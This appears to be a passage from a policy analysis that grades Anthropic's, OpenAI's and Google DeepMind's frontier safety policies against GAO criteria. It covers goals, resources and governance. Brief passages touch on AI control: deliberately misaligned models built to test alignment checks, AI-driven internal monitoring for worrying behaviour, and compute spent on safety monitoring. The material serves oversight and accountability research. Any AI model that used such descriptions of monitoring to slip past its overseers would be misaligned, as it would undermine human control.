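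Anthropic therefore kept its promise in full by finishing the report, but a report is an output, and outsiders still don't know whether the company's safeguards improved. The goal was also easier to meet than its summary suggested. The summary said that Anthropic would "set new Frontier Safety Roadmap goals" based on the analysis, but the details below it allowed the company to set none.

Anthropic said it stopped there because it was starting a major project to improve data retention for certain future models, would explain its thinking in public, and had internal processes that would keep the work moving without a published date. That may well be true. Studying the problem before setting a target was also sensible. But the IRS collected its baseline figures in order to set targets, and Anthropic dropped the subject from its roadmap just when it had enough information to set one. An auditor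 would recommend a replacement goal, such as a date by which the company could detect dangerous use by customers whose data it doesn't keep.

### The security research projects

Anthropic calls its most ambitious security research "moonshot" projects because they are meant to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. Its first goal was only to choose one to three projects by April 1 and start work on them, and it chose two.

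The first project was a small prototype of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, very limited remote connections and matching physical protection. Phase 1, due on May 15, was an inventory of what the company would need and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. The second project, due on September 30, was a prototype of "provable inference", a way of signing a model's outputs to show which weights produced them. This would help the company notice if an attacker had secretly altered a model.

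On May 5, ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic moved Phase 1 to September 30. It said it had decided to put the staff and other resources into its broader security improvements, where it expected a greater safety benefit. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next year or two.

The IRS moved its target because it was going to miss it. Anthropic gave a different reason, and says in its policy that it will try not to make goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Outsiders can't easily tell the two situations apart, because a company with limited staff can nearly always describe a missed deadline as a decision to do something more important. Anthropic could have made its explanation easier to check by bringing forward the date for the security work that benefited from the change, but it left that date at July 1, 2027.

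thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why the goals aren't in the main policy. One practical difference is that Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, while the policy sets no such requirement for the roadmap. That makes it easier to correct a goal that turns out to be misguided, and also easier to postpone an inconvenient one.

Both projects ended reasonably well. In October, Anthropic reported that it had built prototype environments to test how much extreme security would slow its work, made the inventory, and begun using some of the controls. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, despite its doubts in May. It admitted that it had not concentrated on physical security. The signing prototype runs on live systems, and Anthropic now signs all the text that passes between its internal systems. The signing has already caught one rare,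 harmless fault.

Anthropic claims to have "broadly achieved the second goal in full", but a reader can't tell whether "broadly" qualifies "in full". It also renamed the project "inference verification" to allow for other ways of checking a model's outputs. That may be good engineering, but under GAO's clarity attribute, the company should define the new term before claiming success under it.

### The alignment goal and the goals still open

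Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's published account of how it wants its models to behave. The goal due on October 1 was to check systematically that training and behaviour matched the Constitution. Anthropic did much of the work. It kept the published version up to date, assessed its models against it, and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in those assessments.

The company had promised to red-team its own arguments for its models' good behaviour thoroughly, partly by building deliberately misaligned models to see whether its tests would expose them. It did this less extensively than it had intended, although it had been highly confident about everything in this part of the goal except interpretability. Interpretability did become an important part of its assessments.

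Anthropic also stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data, because the check had found nothing beyond what its existing reviews were already catching. That could mean the data was clean or the check was weak. Anthropic could find out by planting bad examples in the sample and counting how many the check detects.

The company retired the goal 18 days after the target date and said it was still considering which goals would work best for alignment. Its one remaining commitment is to publish the current Constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on it. Anthropic had changed that rule in July and called the change a clarification. Previously, the 90 days started with a relevant internal update. Now, a version first used in January might stay private until September if the model trained on it came out in June.

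The roadmap therefore has no dated alignment goal, although alignment is one of its four areas. GAO's balance attribute is meant to catch this kind of gap. The retired goal had also contained something close to an outcome measure. Anthropic's long-term aim was that serious violations of the Constitution in real use, of a kind Claude itself could detect, should be rare or require a jailbreak. Anthropic never attached a number or a date to this aim, although it could count such violations per million conversations and publish a target.

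The open goals are easier to describe than to measure:

- **Security improvements.** Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security fixes. Its summary of the goal doesn't say what share would count. In October, it widened the goal to include the physical security of its data centres.
- **Attack investigations.** The company wants a system that investigates misuse with little or no human help, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. An auditor would want to know what share of known attacks the system should find.
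- **Internal monitoring.** Anthropic plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI look through them for security threats and worrying behaviour. The policy promises to "achieve" this state, while the roadmap's heading for January 1 refers only to "moving toward" it.
- **Policy proposals.** By December 15, the company should publish a proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. For the January proposal on the pace of development, it may publish an explanation of why it decided against one, so it can meet that goal either way.

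Anthropic's policy commits the company to setting new goals when it achieves old ones. Anthropic has directly replaced only one of the five closed goals, the roadmap for policymakers, a little over three months after declaring that goal fulfilled.

### What capability thresholds measure

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies have no equivalent of Anthropic's roadmap. Their most definite standards are capability thresholds. These look like performance measures, because staff test models against them and the results affect what the company does next.

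But a capability threshold measures the hazard a model poses. An airport manager can learn how dangerous the job is by counting the passengers who carry weapons, but has to send testers through with dummy weapons to learn how many the screeners find. Similarly, when a model reaches a biological weapons threshold, the company learns that it needs strong safeguards, but not whether it has them. Reaching the threshold isn't a failure either, since these companies are trying to build more capable models.

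Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how exact a measure of hazard can be. It can be reached if AI progress is twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect, and twice as fast as the best sustained pace it saw before AI contributed much to the research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for a gain of 81 times. The threshold has a baseline and a number, though it has been hard to apply. The policy is nowhere near as precise about how well a safeguard must work.

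Thresholds set a kind of deadline, because the safeguards must be ready when a model reaches one. This can be better than a calendar date if progress is faster than expected. Anthropic considered it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expected to have met most of its goals by then. But its largest security goal isn't due until July. With thresholds alone, outsiders can't see whether a company is on course until the model has arrived, a problem that interim milestones would solve.

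The three policies contain a few standards for the safeguards themselves. Anthropic promises weapons filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", a minimum that its automated attack system could presumably test newer filters against. The company says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", because attackers keep adapting. That is a good reason not to guarantee future results, but the company could still publish its latest test results or set a target for a fixed test.

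Google DeepMind recommends levels of protection against theft from RAND's scale, which describes how capable an attacker the security should withstand. This is the closest any of the three comes to a target for a safeguard, but it is only a recommendation and has no date. Anthropic mentions Security Level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states, but only in its recommendations for the whole industry, which don't count as its own plan.

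None of the three policies sets a numerical target for how well safeguards must prevent misuse. The closest wordings are OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" and Google DeepMind's "acceptable." GAO concluded that without outcome measures, federal cybersecurity leaders had no comprehensive way to tell whether their work was improving security. Readers of these policies likewise have no comprehensive way to tell whether the safeguards are preventing misuse.

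### Whether targets distort the work

Many managers distrust numerical targets because of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once people try to hit it. GAO found a small example at the IRS, where telephone staff could learn too early that a call had been chosen for a customer satisfaction survey and might then treat that caller differently. An AI company could raise its filters' score by training them on the test questions or by having them block any question that mentioned a virus.

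Anthropic's history supports this objection. According to Williams and Freund, the company rewrote its policy partly because the old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher one. Crossing it would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is useful evidence because Anthropic was describing pressure on itself.

However, that pressure came from a measure of hazard, and a high result could have cost the company money. With a target for safeguards, staff look good when the safeguards work. They might still cheat on the test, but a company can make that harder by keeping the questions secret and pairing each measure with another that would worsen if staff gamed the first, such as the share of harmless requests the filters refuse.

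A lack of safety targets also distorts effort, because staff already have other targets, such as release dates and sales. Anthropic makes this point in favour of its roadmap, arguing that public goals act as a "forcing function" for work that needs many departments to cooperate. It credits its policy with having done this for its ASL-3 protections.

The objection is more convincing for exploratory research. If Anthropic had treated May 15 as fixed, it might have taken people away from security fixes it considered more valuable. Exploratory projects need only a date for deciding what to do next. But weapons filters are no longer exploratory. Anthropic has tested three generations of them against people and software, so it has what it needs to set a target.

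### The verdicts

All three policies partially address this characteristic. Anthropic is well ahead because of its roadmap. For full credit, Anthropic would need to state how much risk it will accept, publish at least one target for how well its safeguards work, and set a dated goal for alignment.

| Policy | Goals, subordinate objectives, activities and performance measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | **Partially addressed.** Dated goals, a public record of every change, and one goal tested against a baseline; no risk tolerance, no dated alignment goal and no numerical target for safeguards |
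| OpenAI | **Partially addressed.** Specific activities, clear criteria for choosing priorities and required reports on safeguards; no stated likelihood of harm it will accept, no dated safety goals and no numerical target for safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | **Partially addressed.** Specific activities, a yearly review and recommended security levels; no risk tolerance, no dated safety goals and no numerical target for safeguards against misuse |

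## Money, staff and computing power committed

A goal with a deadline is of little use if nobody has the time or equipment to reach it. GAO's fourth characteristic covers what a strategy will cost, what kinds of resources it needs, where they will come from, and which risks should get them first. Yim adds that a strategy should begin to settle who pays and how the funding will continue in later years.

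Readers can check these plans if they are linked to the budget. The 2003 cyberspace strategy, for instance, tied a warning network for government operation centers to that year's federal budget, so a member of Congress could look up the request. Only one of the other six strategies that Yim reviewed had such a link. None of the seven got full credit for resources, so they set a low standard for the companies to beat.

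An AI company's main resources are money, skilled staff and computing power. Because a company funds its own safety work, it is useful to ask what other work those resources would have supported. While a chip is being used to test a model for weapons knowledge, it can't be used to serve paying customers or train the next model.

### What the policies promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for overseeing how the company carries out the policy, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". This is useful because one person has the job of noticing a shortage. But Anthropic gives no amount and no test of what is sufficient, so the officer could approve five people or five hundred and still keep the promise. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for "appropriate" resources.

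Anthropic also promises to "resource and complete" its most ambitious security research, again without stating an amount. An appendix comes closer to what GAO calls an economic principle. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Here the company weighs a safeguard's cost against the risk it removes, but only after a competitor has adopted it.

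The first version of Anthropic's policy had staff use 1% of compute for elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do during a test. In October 2024, the company replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated.

The new requirement is arguably better, because testers who followed the 1% rule would underestimate the model's capabilities if real attackers put in more effort than the rule required. But an outsider with access to the company's records could have checked the 1%, whereas "expected efforts" depends on the company's own estimate of what attackers would do. Anthropic could have kept both advantages by setting a minimum share and promising to exceed it when attackers were likely to do more.

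OpenAI and Google DeepMind direct more effort toward greater dangers, but neither specifies a budget, number of staff or amount of compute for the work. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models at its Critical level, and its testers prioritise biological weapons over chemical ones. Google DeepMind examines a model more closely once it has reached an alert threshold, and recommends stronger security for more dangerous abilities. GAO would recognise these as risk management principles.

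### What the companies disclose elsewhere

In a survey for its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the approximate number of full-time technical employees on each safety research team. The institute reports that OpenAI named two leaders and eight teams or projects, including interpretability and dangerous capability evaluations, but gave no numbers. Anthropic and Meta also named teams without numbers, and the published table has no answer from Google DeepMind. Only Z.ai gave a figure, reporting "10+" people working on immediate product safety. Z.ai has no published safety policy and got a D- overall, so whether a company gives a number does not indicate the quality of its safety work.

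Anthropic has disclosed more about compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that each company report how much of its AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic published its own figures as a first example. It estimated that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute from July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*). AI-driven research and development used about 12% in the same week.

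A federal auditor would welcome this disclosure. However, it covers only one week, and a single large training run could make an ordinary week's safety share look small. It is also hard to convert into money because it is a share of research compute rather than of all compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Safety compute would have cost about $180 million for the quarter if research took 30% of that spending, or $360 million if it took 60%.

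Anthropic had another chance to publish figures when it listed on the stock market. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) tells investors that the company must balance their financial interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. Investors might reasonably want to know what that purpose costs them. American accounting rules require companies to report their research and development spending, but not to separate safety research from the rest.

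In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists ten main takeaways from the filing, including $131 billion on hand and roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. None gives an amount for safety. He thinks the company is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would make sense in a document written to sell shares. With that much cash, Anthropic's safety teams probably run short of chips and experienced researchers before they run short of money, so a budget in dollars alone would leave out important limits on their work.

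Neither of the two large figures associated with OpenAI measures what it spends on carrying out its Preparedness Framework. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected with the company, has initially committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience". In March 2026 it promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. The resilience money is meant to support independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. That may do a lot of good, but readers don't know how the $25 billion is divided between the two areas, and funding outside testers doesn't add staff to work on OpenAI's own safeguards.

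The other figure is OpenAI's estimate of the extra compute needed for the monitoring it introduced in August, reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A training run that would have needed 100 units of compute now needs about 120, so monitoring takes about a sixth of the new total. The estimate applies only to monitored runs and is unrelated to an earlier, better-known 20% figure.

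### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike would lead it. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. No AI company had made such a large numerical promise about safety research before.

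Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after creating it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Later that month, Fortune spoke to people familiar with the team. They said the team had never received anything close to 20% and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

The wording of OpenAI's pledge makes it hard to prove that the company broke it. "Secured to date" fixed the amount at what the company had secured by July 2023, which may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received. The pledge also set no schedule for the four years, which end in July 2027. OpenAI could have provided a quarter of the compute each year or nearly all of it in the last year, and Fortune's sources said the team itself didn't know which the company meant.

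The fixed amount also made the promise smaller than it sounded. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and kept its promise by giving the team 5 units in each of the four years, 20 in total. Josh You finds that OpenAI's spending on compute has about tripled each year. If its compute grew at the same rate, the team's share would fall from 5% in the first year to 1.7%, 0.6% and finally 0.2%.

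An auditor would want a pledge like this to also include a baseline in units that someone could check, an amount for each year, and regular reports on what the team received. With those, the problem Leike complained about would have been on record within months. Even so, the 20% figure was more useful than a promise of "sufficient resources" would have been, because reporters could ask whether the team had received that share and former staff could say that it hadn't.

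### Moving staff between security goals

In May 2026, Anthropic delayed its extreme-security research to put more resources into broader security improvements. It gave no amounts, so readers have to trust that the broader improvements were more beneficial.

If the company moved ten engineers to the broader improvements and 200 people were already working on them, the team would grow by 5%, and it would be hard to see why that was worth a delay of four and a half months. With only 20 people already on the team, the same move would increase it by half, and the decision would look sensible. The information Anthropic published is consistent with either team size.

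Readers also can't tell why the engineers had to come from another security project. A company with billions of dollars might have hired more people or borrowed them from product teams. It may have had good reasons not to, since new staff take months to learn a company's systems and few engineers know how to protect a model from a foreign intelligence service. But if safety goals compete only with each other for a fixed number of people, that number matters more than the order of the goals, and Anthropic's roadmap gives only the order.

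### A one-page resource table

GAO doesn't prescribe a format for costs. The table below shows one way a company could cover the main elements on a single page. The company and its figures are invented. It spends $10 billion on compute this year and expects to spend $15 billion next year, and each employee costs it $1 million a year. Each cell gives this year's figure, then next year's.

| Work | Staff | Share of all compute | Cost in $ millions |
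|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 60 → 90 | 0.5% → 0.5% | 110 → 165 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 150 → 200 | 2% → 2% | 350 → 500 |
| Protecting model weights | 200 → 300 | 0.5% → 0.5% | 250 → 375 |
| Alignment research and internal monitoring | 120 → 160 | 2% → 3% | 320 → 610 |
| Governance and outside review | 20 → 30 | 0% → 0% | 20 → 30 |
| **Total** | **550 → 780** | **5% → 6%** | **1,050 → 1,680** |

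Nearly half of the extra money goes to alignment and monitoring, so the company presumably considers that its most urgent problem, and its risk assessment should reflect that. The testing budget grows by half, but testing's share of compute stays the same. If the company planned to release twice as many models next year, an auditor would ask whether the testers could keep up.

The table would need notes explaining what the extra compute displaces, such as service to customers or research on more capable models, and how the company counts people and chips that serve more than one purpose. The notes would also list any large transfer within a row. Both of Anthropic's security goals would fall under "Protecting model weights", so the table alone would not show the move in May. The company should also be able to match the total to its accounts, as a federal strategy would link to the budget.

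### Whether safety work can be counted separately

Companies could object that much of their safety work also serves commercial purposes. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less dangerous and a better product. Strong security keeps a model away from both terrorists and competitors. A company's safety budget will look much larger if it counts all of this work than if it counts only work with no commercial use.

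Governments also have to judge which spending counts toward a goal, and they publish figures anyway. The White House budget office's 2003 report on combating terrorism gave a total of $52.7 billion for fiscal year 2004, divided by agency. The total included $368 million for the Department of Agriculture and $2 million for the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Neither department works mainly on terrorism, so someone had to decide how much of their work counted. The figures were still useful because Congress could compare agencies and ask about changes.

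AI companies have simple ways to count the staff and computing power they commit to safety. The Future of Life Institute told them to count each employee once, by primary team. For compute, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of everything its chips do. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of work, the user and the model. The paper's sample log includes a program that screens for misuse, labeled as monitoring. The company would add up the entries and publish the totals.

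Dean and Larsen designed this system to verify a slowdown in AI development, so they mainly want to separate research on more capable models from everything else. In their example, that research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. They warn that a determined company could cheat a basic version of the log, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be enough to tell 66% from 20%, but it might be too coarse to measure safety work if a company spends only a few percent of its compute on it. Public totals for safety are therefore likely to be rough for some time. If a company uses the same counting rule every year, the change in its total would be more reliable than the total itself.

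Anthropic's staff estimated that safety took 6% of the company's research compute, which required them to decide what counted as safety. Their estimate weakens the case against counting the resources companies devote to safety.

Commercial sensitivity is a better reason for withholding exact chip counts, but companies can publish percentages instead, as Anthropic has. Headcounts are even less sensitive, because companies publicly name their safety teams and recruit for them. Some details are commercially sensitive, such as which security weaknesses a company is paying to fix, but a one-page table doesn't need to include them.

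*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to show that committing a constant share of compute to safety research in advance sacrifices little, even though nobody yet knows how productive that research will be. This responds to another objection a company might raise, that it can't fix a budget before it knows which safety research will work. In the model, an AI company divides its compute among research on more capable models, safety research and customers, while a regulator tries to reduce the chance of catastrophe without taking too much from customers or delaying progress too long. The exception to the finding is when safety work also makes models more capable, so the overlap between the two affects the case for committing in advance as well as how safety spending is counted.

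In the same model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody has measured, so they can't be used to set a real company's budget. But they suggest that the timing of safety spending matters as well as the amount. OpenAI's pledge allowed the company to leave most of the compute until the fourth year.

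The most serious limitation is that resources are only an input. A company could meet a 10% target by running pointless experiments, and a team of twenty good researchers may achieve more than a team of two hundred. GAO's criteria address this by covering results separately, under goals and performance measures. Readers need both assessments because a company could miss a goal because its plan was bad or because the plan lacked funding, and those problems have different remedies.

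### The verdicts

All three policies partially address this characteristic, but only because it includes risk management. If it covered only money, staff and compute, all three verdicts would be "not addressed". Under GAO's 2004 rule, references that are too vague, such as "sufficient resources", earn no credit. Anthropic's 6% figure appears outside its policy and supporting documents, so it doesn't change the verdict.

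| Policy | Resources, investments and risk management |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | **Partially addressed.** An officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", and the company will try to match competitors' better safeguards at similar cost; no amounts for money, staff or compute, and no link to a budget |
| OpenAI | **Partially addressed.** Stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and stated priorities among risks; no amounts attached to its tests, reports or safeguards, and no link to a budget |
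| Google DeepMind | **Partially addressed.** Closer analysis and stronger recommended security as models become more dangerous; no amounts attached to its tests, safety cases or security levels, and no link to a budget |

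## Who decides and who answers for the decision inside the company

GAO's fifth characteristic covers who leads, who supports, who oversees the leaders, and how an organisation settles disputes. This matters at AI companies because even a well-funded safety team can be overruled on a release.

The table follows the decision to release a powerful new model through the three graded policies.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
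|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the risk assessment | The company's subject experts | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who advises | Other staff and usually outside experts | Safety Advisory Group | Internal and outside experts "as needed" |
| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates | "The appropriate governance function" |
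| Who can overrule | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if marginal risk plays a major role; otherwise not specified | Board of directors | Not specified |
| What the board sees | The Risk Report, the decision and internal feedback | Whatever its safety committee requires, plus "visibility into processes" | Not specified |

### Two approvers at Anthropic

At Anthropic, specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The specialists who draft the report therefore don't decide whether to release a model.

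Joint approval suggests that either person can block a release, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly or explain what happens if the two disagree. It also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. If the chief executive can do both, an officer who blocked too many releases could lose the job.

After approving a report, the two promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decision and the internal feedback. Directors can therefore read criticism from inside the company. But they normally receive these documents after the decision, and the policy gives them no explicit power to reverse it.

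The exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The rule is sensible because any company in a race will be tempted by the argument, and somebody other than management should test it.

The rule requires approval of a Risk Report, but Anthropic doesn't publish one with each new model. If the company relied on marginal risk to release a model between reports, it is unclear whether the board and the trust would have to approve first.

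In April 2026, the trust began receiving regular briefings from Anthropic and gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the choice of reviewers. It can therefore get a second opinion on what management tells it, but the policy gives it no power to stop a release except under the marginal risk rule.

### OpenAI's advisory group and board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. It receives a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose changes. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or a designated deputy, who makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk.

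On settling disputes, this is the clearest of the three policies. If the safety and product teams disagree, the chief executive decides.

The advisers are in a weak position, though. The chief executive or deputy appoints the group's members to one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decisions for the group. OpenAI adds that its leaders can decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the group. The chief executive could still replace stubborn members within a year, so this would achieve less than it seems to. It might help more if the chief executive had to explain to the board in writing every decision that went against the group's advice.

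OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course, the strongest power any of the three policies gives to directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from management. But OpenAI doesn't list any report the committee must receive, whereas Anthropic's directors get the Risk Report without asking. An auditor would want directors to have the information and the stated power to act on it, preferably before release.

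Readers also need two documents to work out which directors are responsible. The Preparedness Framework refers to the committee of the "OpenAI Board of Directors". In its legal document of May 2026, OpenAI places the committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation and gives the board of an Irish subsidiary oversight for EU purposes. The legal document refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

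### Google DeepMind's unnamed bodies

Google DeepMind describes its internal governance as "well-established and comprehensive", with responsibilities "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The paragraph containing this description doesn't name an officer, team or committee. Elsewhere in the framework, "the appropriate governance function" accepts or rejects the remaining risk. It can also let the company skip the usual assessment of dangerous capabilities for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

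The framework used to be more specific. According to Stelling and colleagues, version 2.0 named the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can.) The list used "and/or", so it was unclear which council would decide, but readers at least knew where to direct questions. Version 3.0 replaced the names with the current phrase in September 2025, and the April 2026 revision didn't restore them.

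Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. It also says that an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on long-term opportunities and risks. The forum may well be the "appropriate governance function", but Google doesn't say so, or explain who sits on the forum and who can overrule it. The framework doesn't rely on the progress report, so naming the two bodies there earns no credit here. Google DeepMind could easily have named them in the revised framework it published two months later.

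*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI team member, welcomes much of the April revision but calls the governance section thin. It points out that readers still can't tell who is responsible for each decision, how staff escalate a problem, who can block a release, or what happens when teams disagree. GAO rejected a similar assurance in its quantum computing review and wanted the roles in writing.

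### Should one officer interpret the policy and approve releases?

GAO also writes the internal control standards that federal agencies must follow, known as the Green Book. Under these standards, managers should divide key duties among different people so that no one controls every important part of a transaction. For example, an official who orders laptops shouldn't also approve the payment and confirm that the laptops arrived. When three people split these duties, they are much more likely to catch a mistake or fraud by one of them.

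Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has several duties that the Green Book would normally divide among different people. The officer proposes changes to the policy, makes judgement calls on what it means, oversees how staff carry it out, and approves releases under it. The officer is also among those who receive reports that the company has broken it.

Suppose a draft Risk Report mentions that two competitors already sell equally dangerous models. The officer has to decide whether this argument plays a "major role" in the case for release, but Anthropic doesn't define that term. If the officer decides the role is minor, the officer and the chief executive can approve the report themselves. If it is major, they also need approval from the board and the trust. The officer's interpretation therefore determines whether anyone besides the two of them has to approve the report. This can go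 wrong even if everyone is honest, because people working to a deadline can sincerely prefer the convenient reading of a vague term.

The officer can settle most questions about what the policy means. Anthropic could argue that anyone who applies a rule has to interpret it, and that the officer knows the policy best. Sending all of these questions to the board would be slow and pointless. But the officer shouldn't have the last word on whether a decision needs outside approval. The trust could settle those cases, and the officer could send the board a list of other important interpretations.

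Anthropic already has a similar arrangement for redactions. The officer, the chief executive, the board and the trust can each declare a Risk Report "significantly redacted", which can trigger an outside review. If the officer decides against making that declaration, any of the other three can still make it.

Other checks reduce the risk further. The chief executive must agree to each approval, but also has strong commercial reasons to release a model. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the information is highly sensitive and the company is growing. Two hundred employees are still many potential critics, though Anthropic doesn't explain who chooses them.

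At OpenAI, the chief executive appoints the advisers, approves releases and has the final say on changes to the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes but only makes a recommendation. At Anthropic, the board must approve changes to the company's policy. The difference matters now because OpenAI is rewriting its framework, which is meant to constrain the chief executive's decisions. Unless OpenAI's board intervenes, the chief executive will also decide what the new version says.

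Nobody outside Google can apply this test to Google DeepMind, because its framework doesn't identify the people who hold the duties.

### Risk officers and internal auditors

Many banks have a chief risk officer, whose job is to challenge the managers who bring in business. Stelling and colleagues looked for an equivalent in twelve AI companies' policies. Nine companies scored 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, far ahead of the rest. It lost points because the researchers couldn't tell whether its officer makes decisions or challenges them. In the current version of its policy, the officer appears to do both.

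Internal auditors provide another check, since they report to the organisation's board instead of to the managers they examine. GAO's inspector general, who found the errors in GAO's own staff measures, does a similar job. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored 0% for internal audit. Google DeepMind scored 10% and Anthropic 25%. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because it includes its safety policy in the scope of its independent internal audit. Anthropic's current policy commits the company to regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but doesn't specify who conducts them or who sees the results.

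A company that scored 0% may have good auditors that its policy doesn't mention, and the scores predate the current versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies. Even so, the companies scored much lower on auditing than on explaining how they decide whether to proceed with a model, where nine of the twelve scored at least 50%.

Naming the people in charge takes little text. The policy of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, does it by setting up a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Stelling and colleagues gave it 90% for having a management-level risk committee, a criterion on which the median was again 0%. SaferAI contributed to the policy, but any reader can confirm that it lists the four posts.

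### Staff who report problems

Employees are often the first to notice that a company has skipped a test, and reporting it can end their careers. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or by name. They can take the report to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't work under that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, they must be able to take it to at least one board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, keep a record and protect the person who reported from retaliation.

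Anthropic's board receives an update on these reports every quarter, including those the company found unsubstantiated, so managers can't keep a complaint from the directors by dismissing it. If staff filed nine complaints in a year and management upheld none, the directors would at least see the pattern. When the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" also tell the public.

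In March 2026, Anthropic published a revised policy on reporting and retaliation that added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Many people who have a concern aren't sure that anyone has broken a rule, and asking an informal question is a much smaller step than making an accusation.

The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. This is worth having in writing because such agreements can undermine a whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute considers the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but finds that Meta has undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

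OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about its framework through a separate Raising Concerns Policy, and promises to investigate and correct confirmed breaches. The framework contains no promise about retaliation and no requirement to tell the board, so staff have to look for any such protection in the separate policy. Stelling and colleagues scored OpenAI 25% and Anthropic 90% on "speak-up culture". Google DeepMind's framework has no section on staff reports.

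### The case for small groups and fast decisions

Companies could defend these arrangements by arguing that small groups make better decisions. If fifteen people share a decision, each can assume that someone else has checked the details, and nobody feels responsible for a bad result. With one or two approvers, it is clear who is responsible. GAO's criteria partly support this argument, since they include whether a strategy identifies who leads and who supports. Small groups also leak less, which matters when a report describes how a model could help make a weapon.

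Deciding quickly can also improve safety. If users discover on a Saturday night that a model will design pathogens, the company shouldn't wait for a committee before switching the model off.

But that argument supports letting one person stop a model quickly, not letting one person release a model quickly, because the public rarely suffers if a release comes a few days late. A company could let any senior safety official pause a model alone but require separate approvals to launch one. None of the three policies contains such a rule.

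OpenAI's leaders can bypass the advisory group, whether to restrict a model or to loosen restrictions on one. The framework already has a fast track for urgent risks, in which the group speeds up its review and its chair works with the chief executive on an immediate response. Most emergencies therefore don't require leaders to decide without the group. OpenAI could let them do so only when the decision restricts a model.

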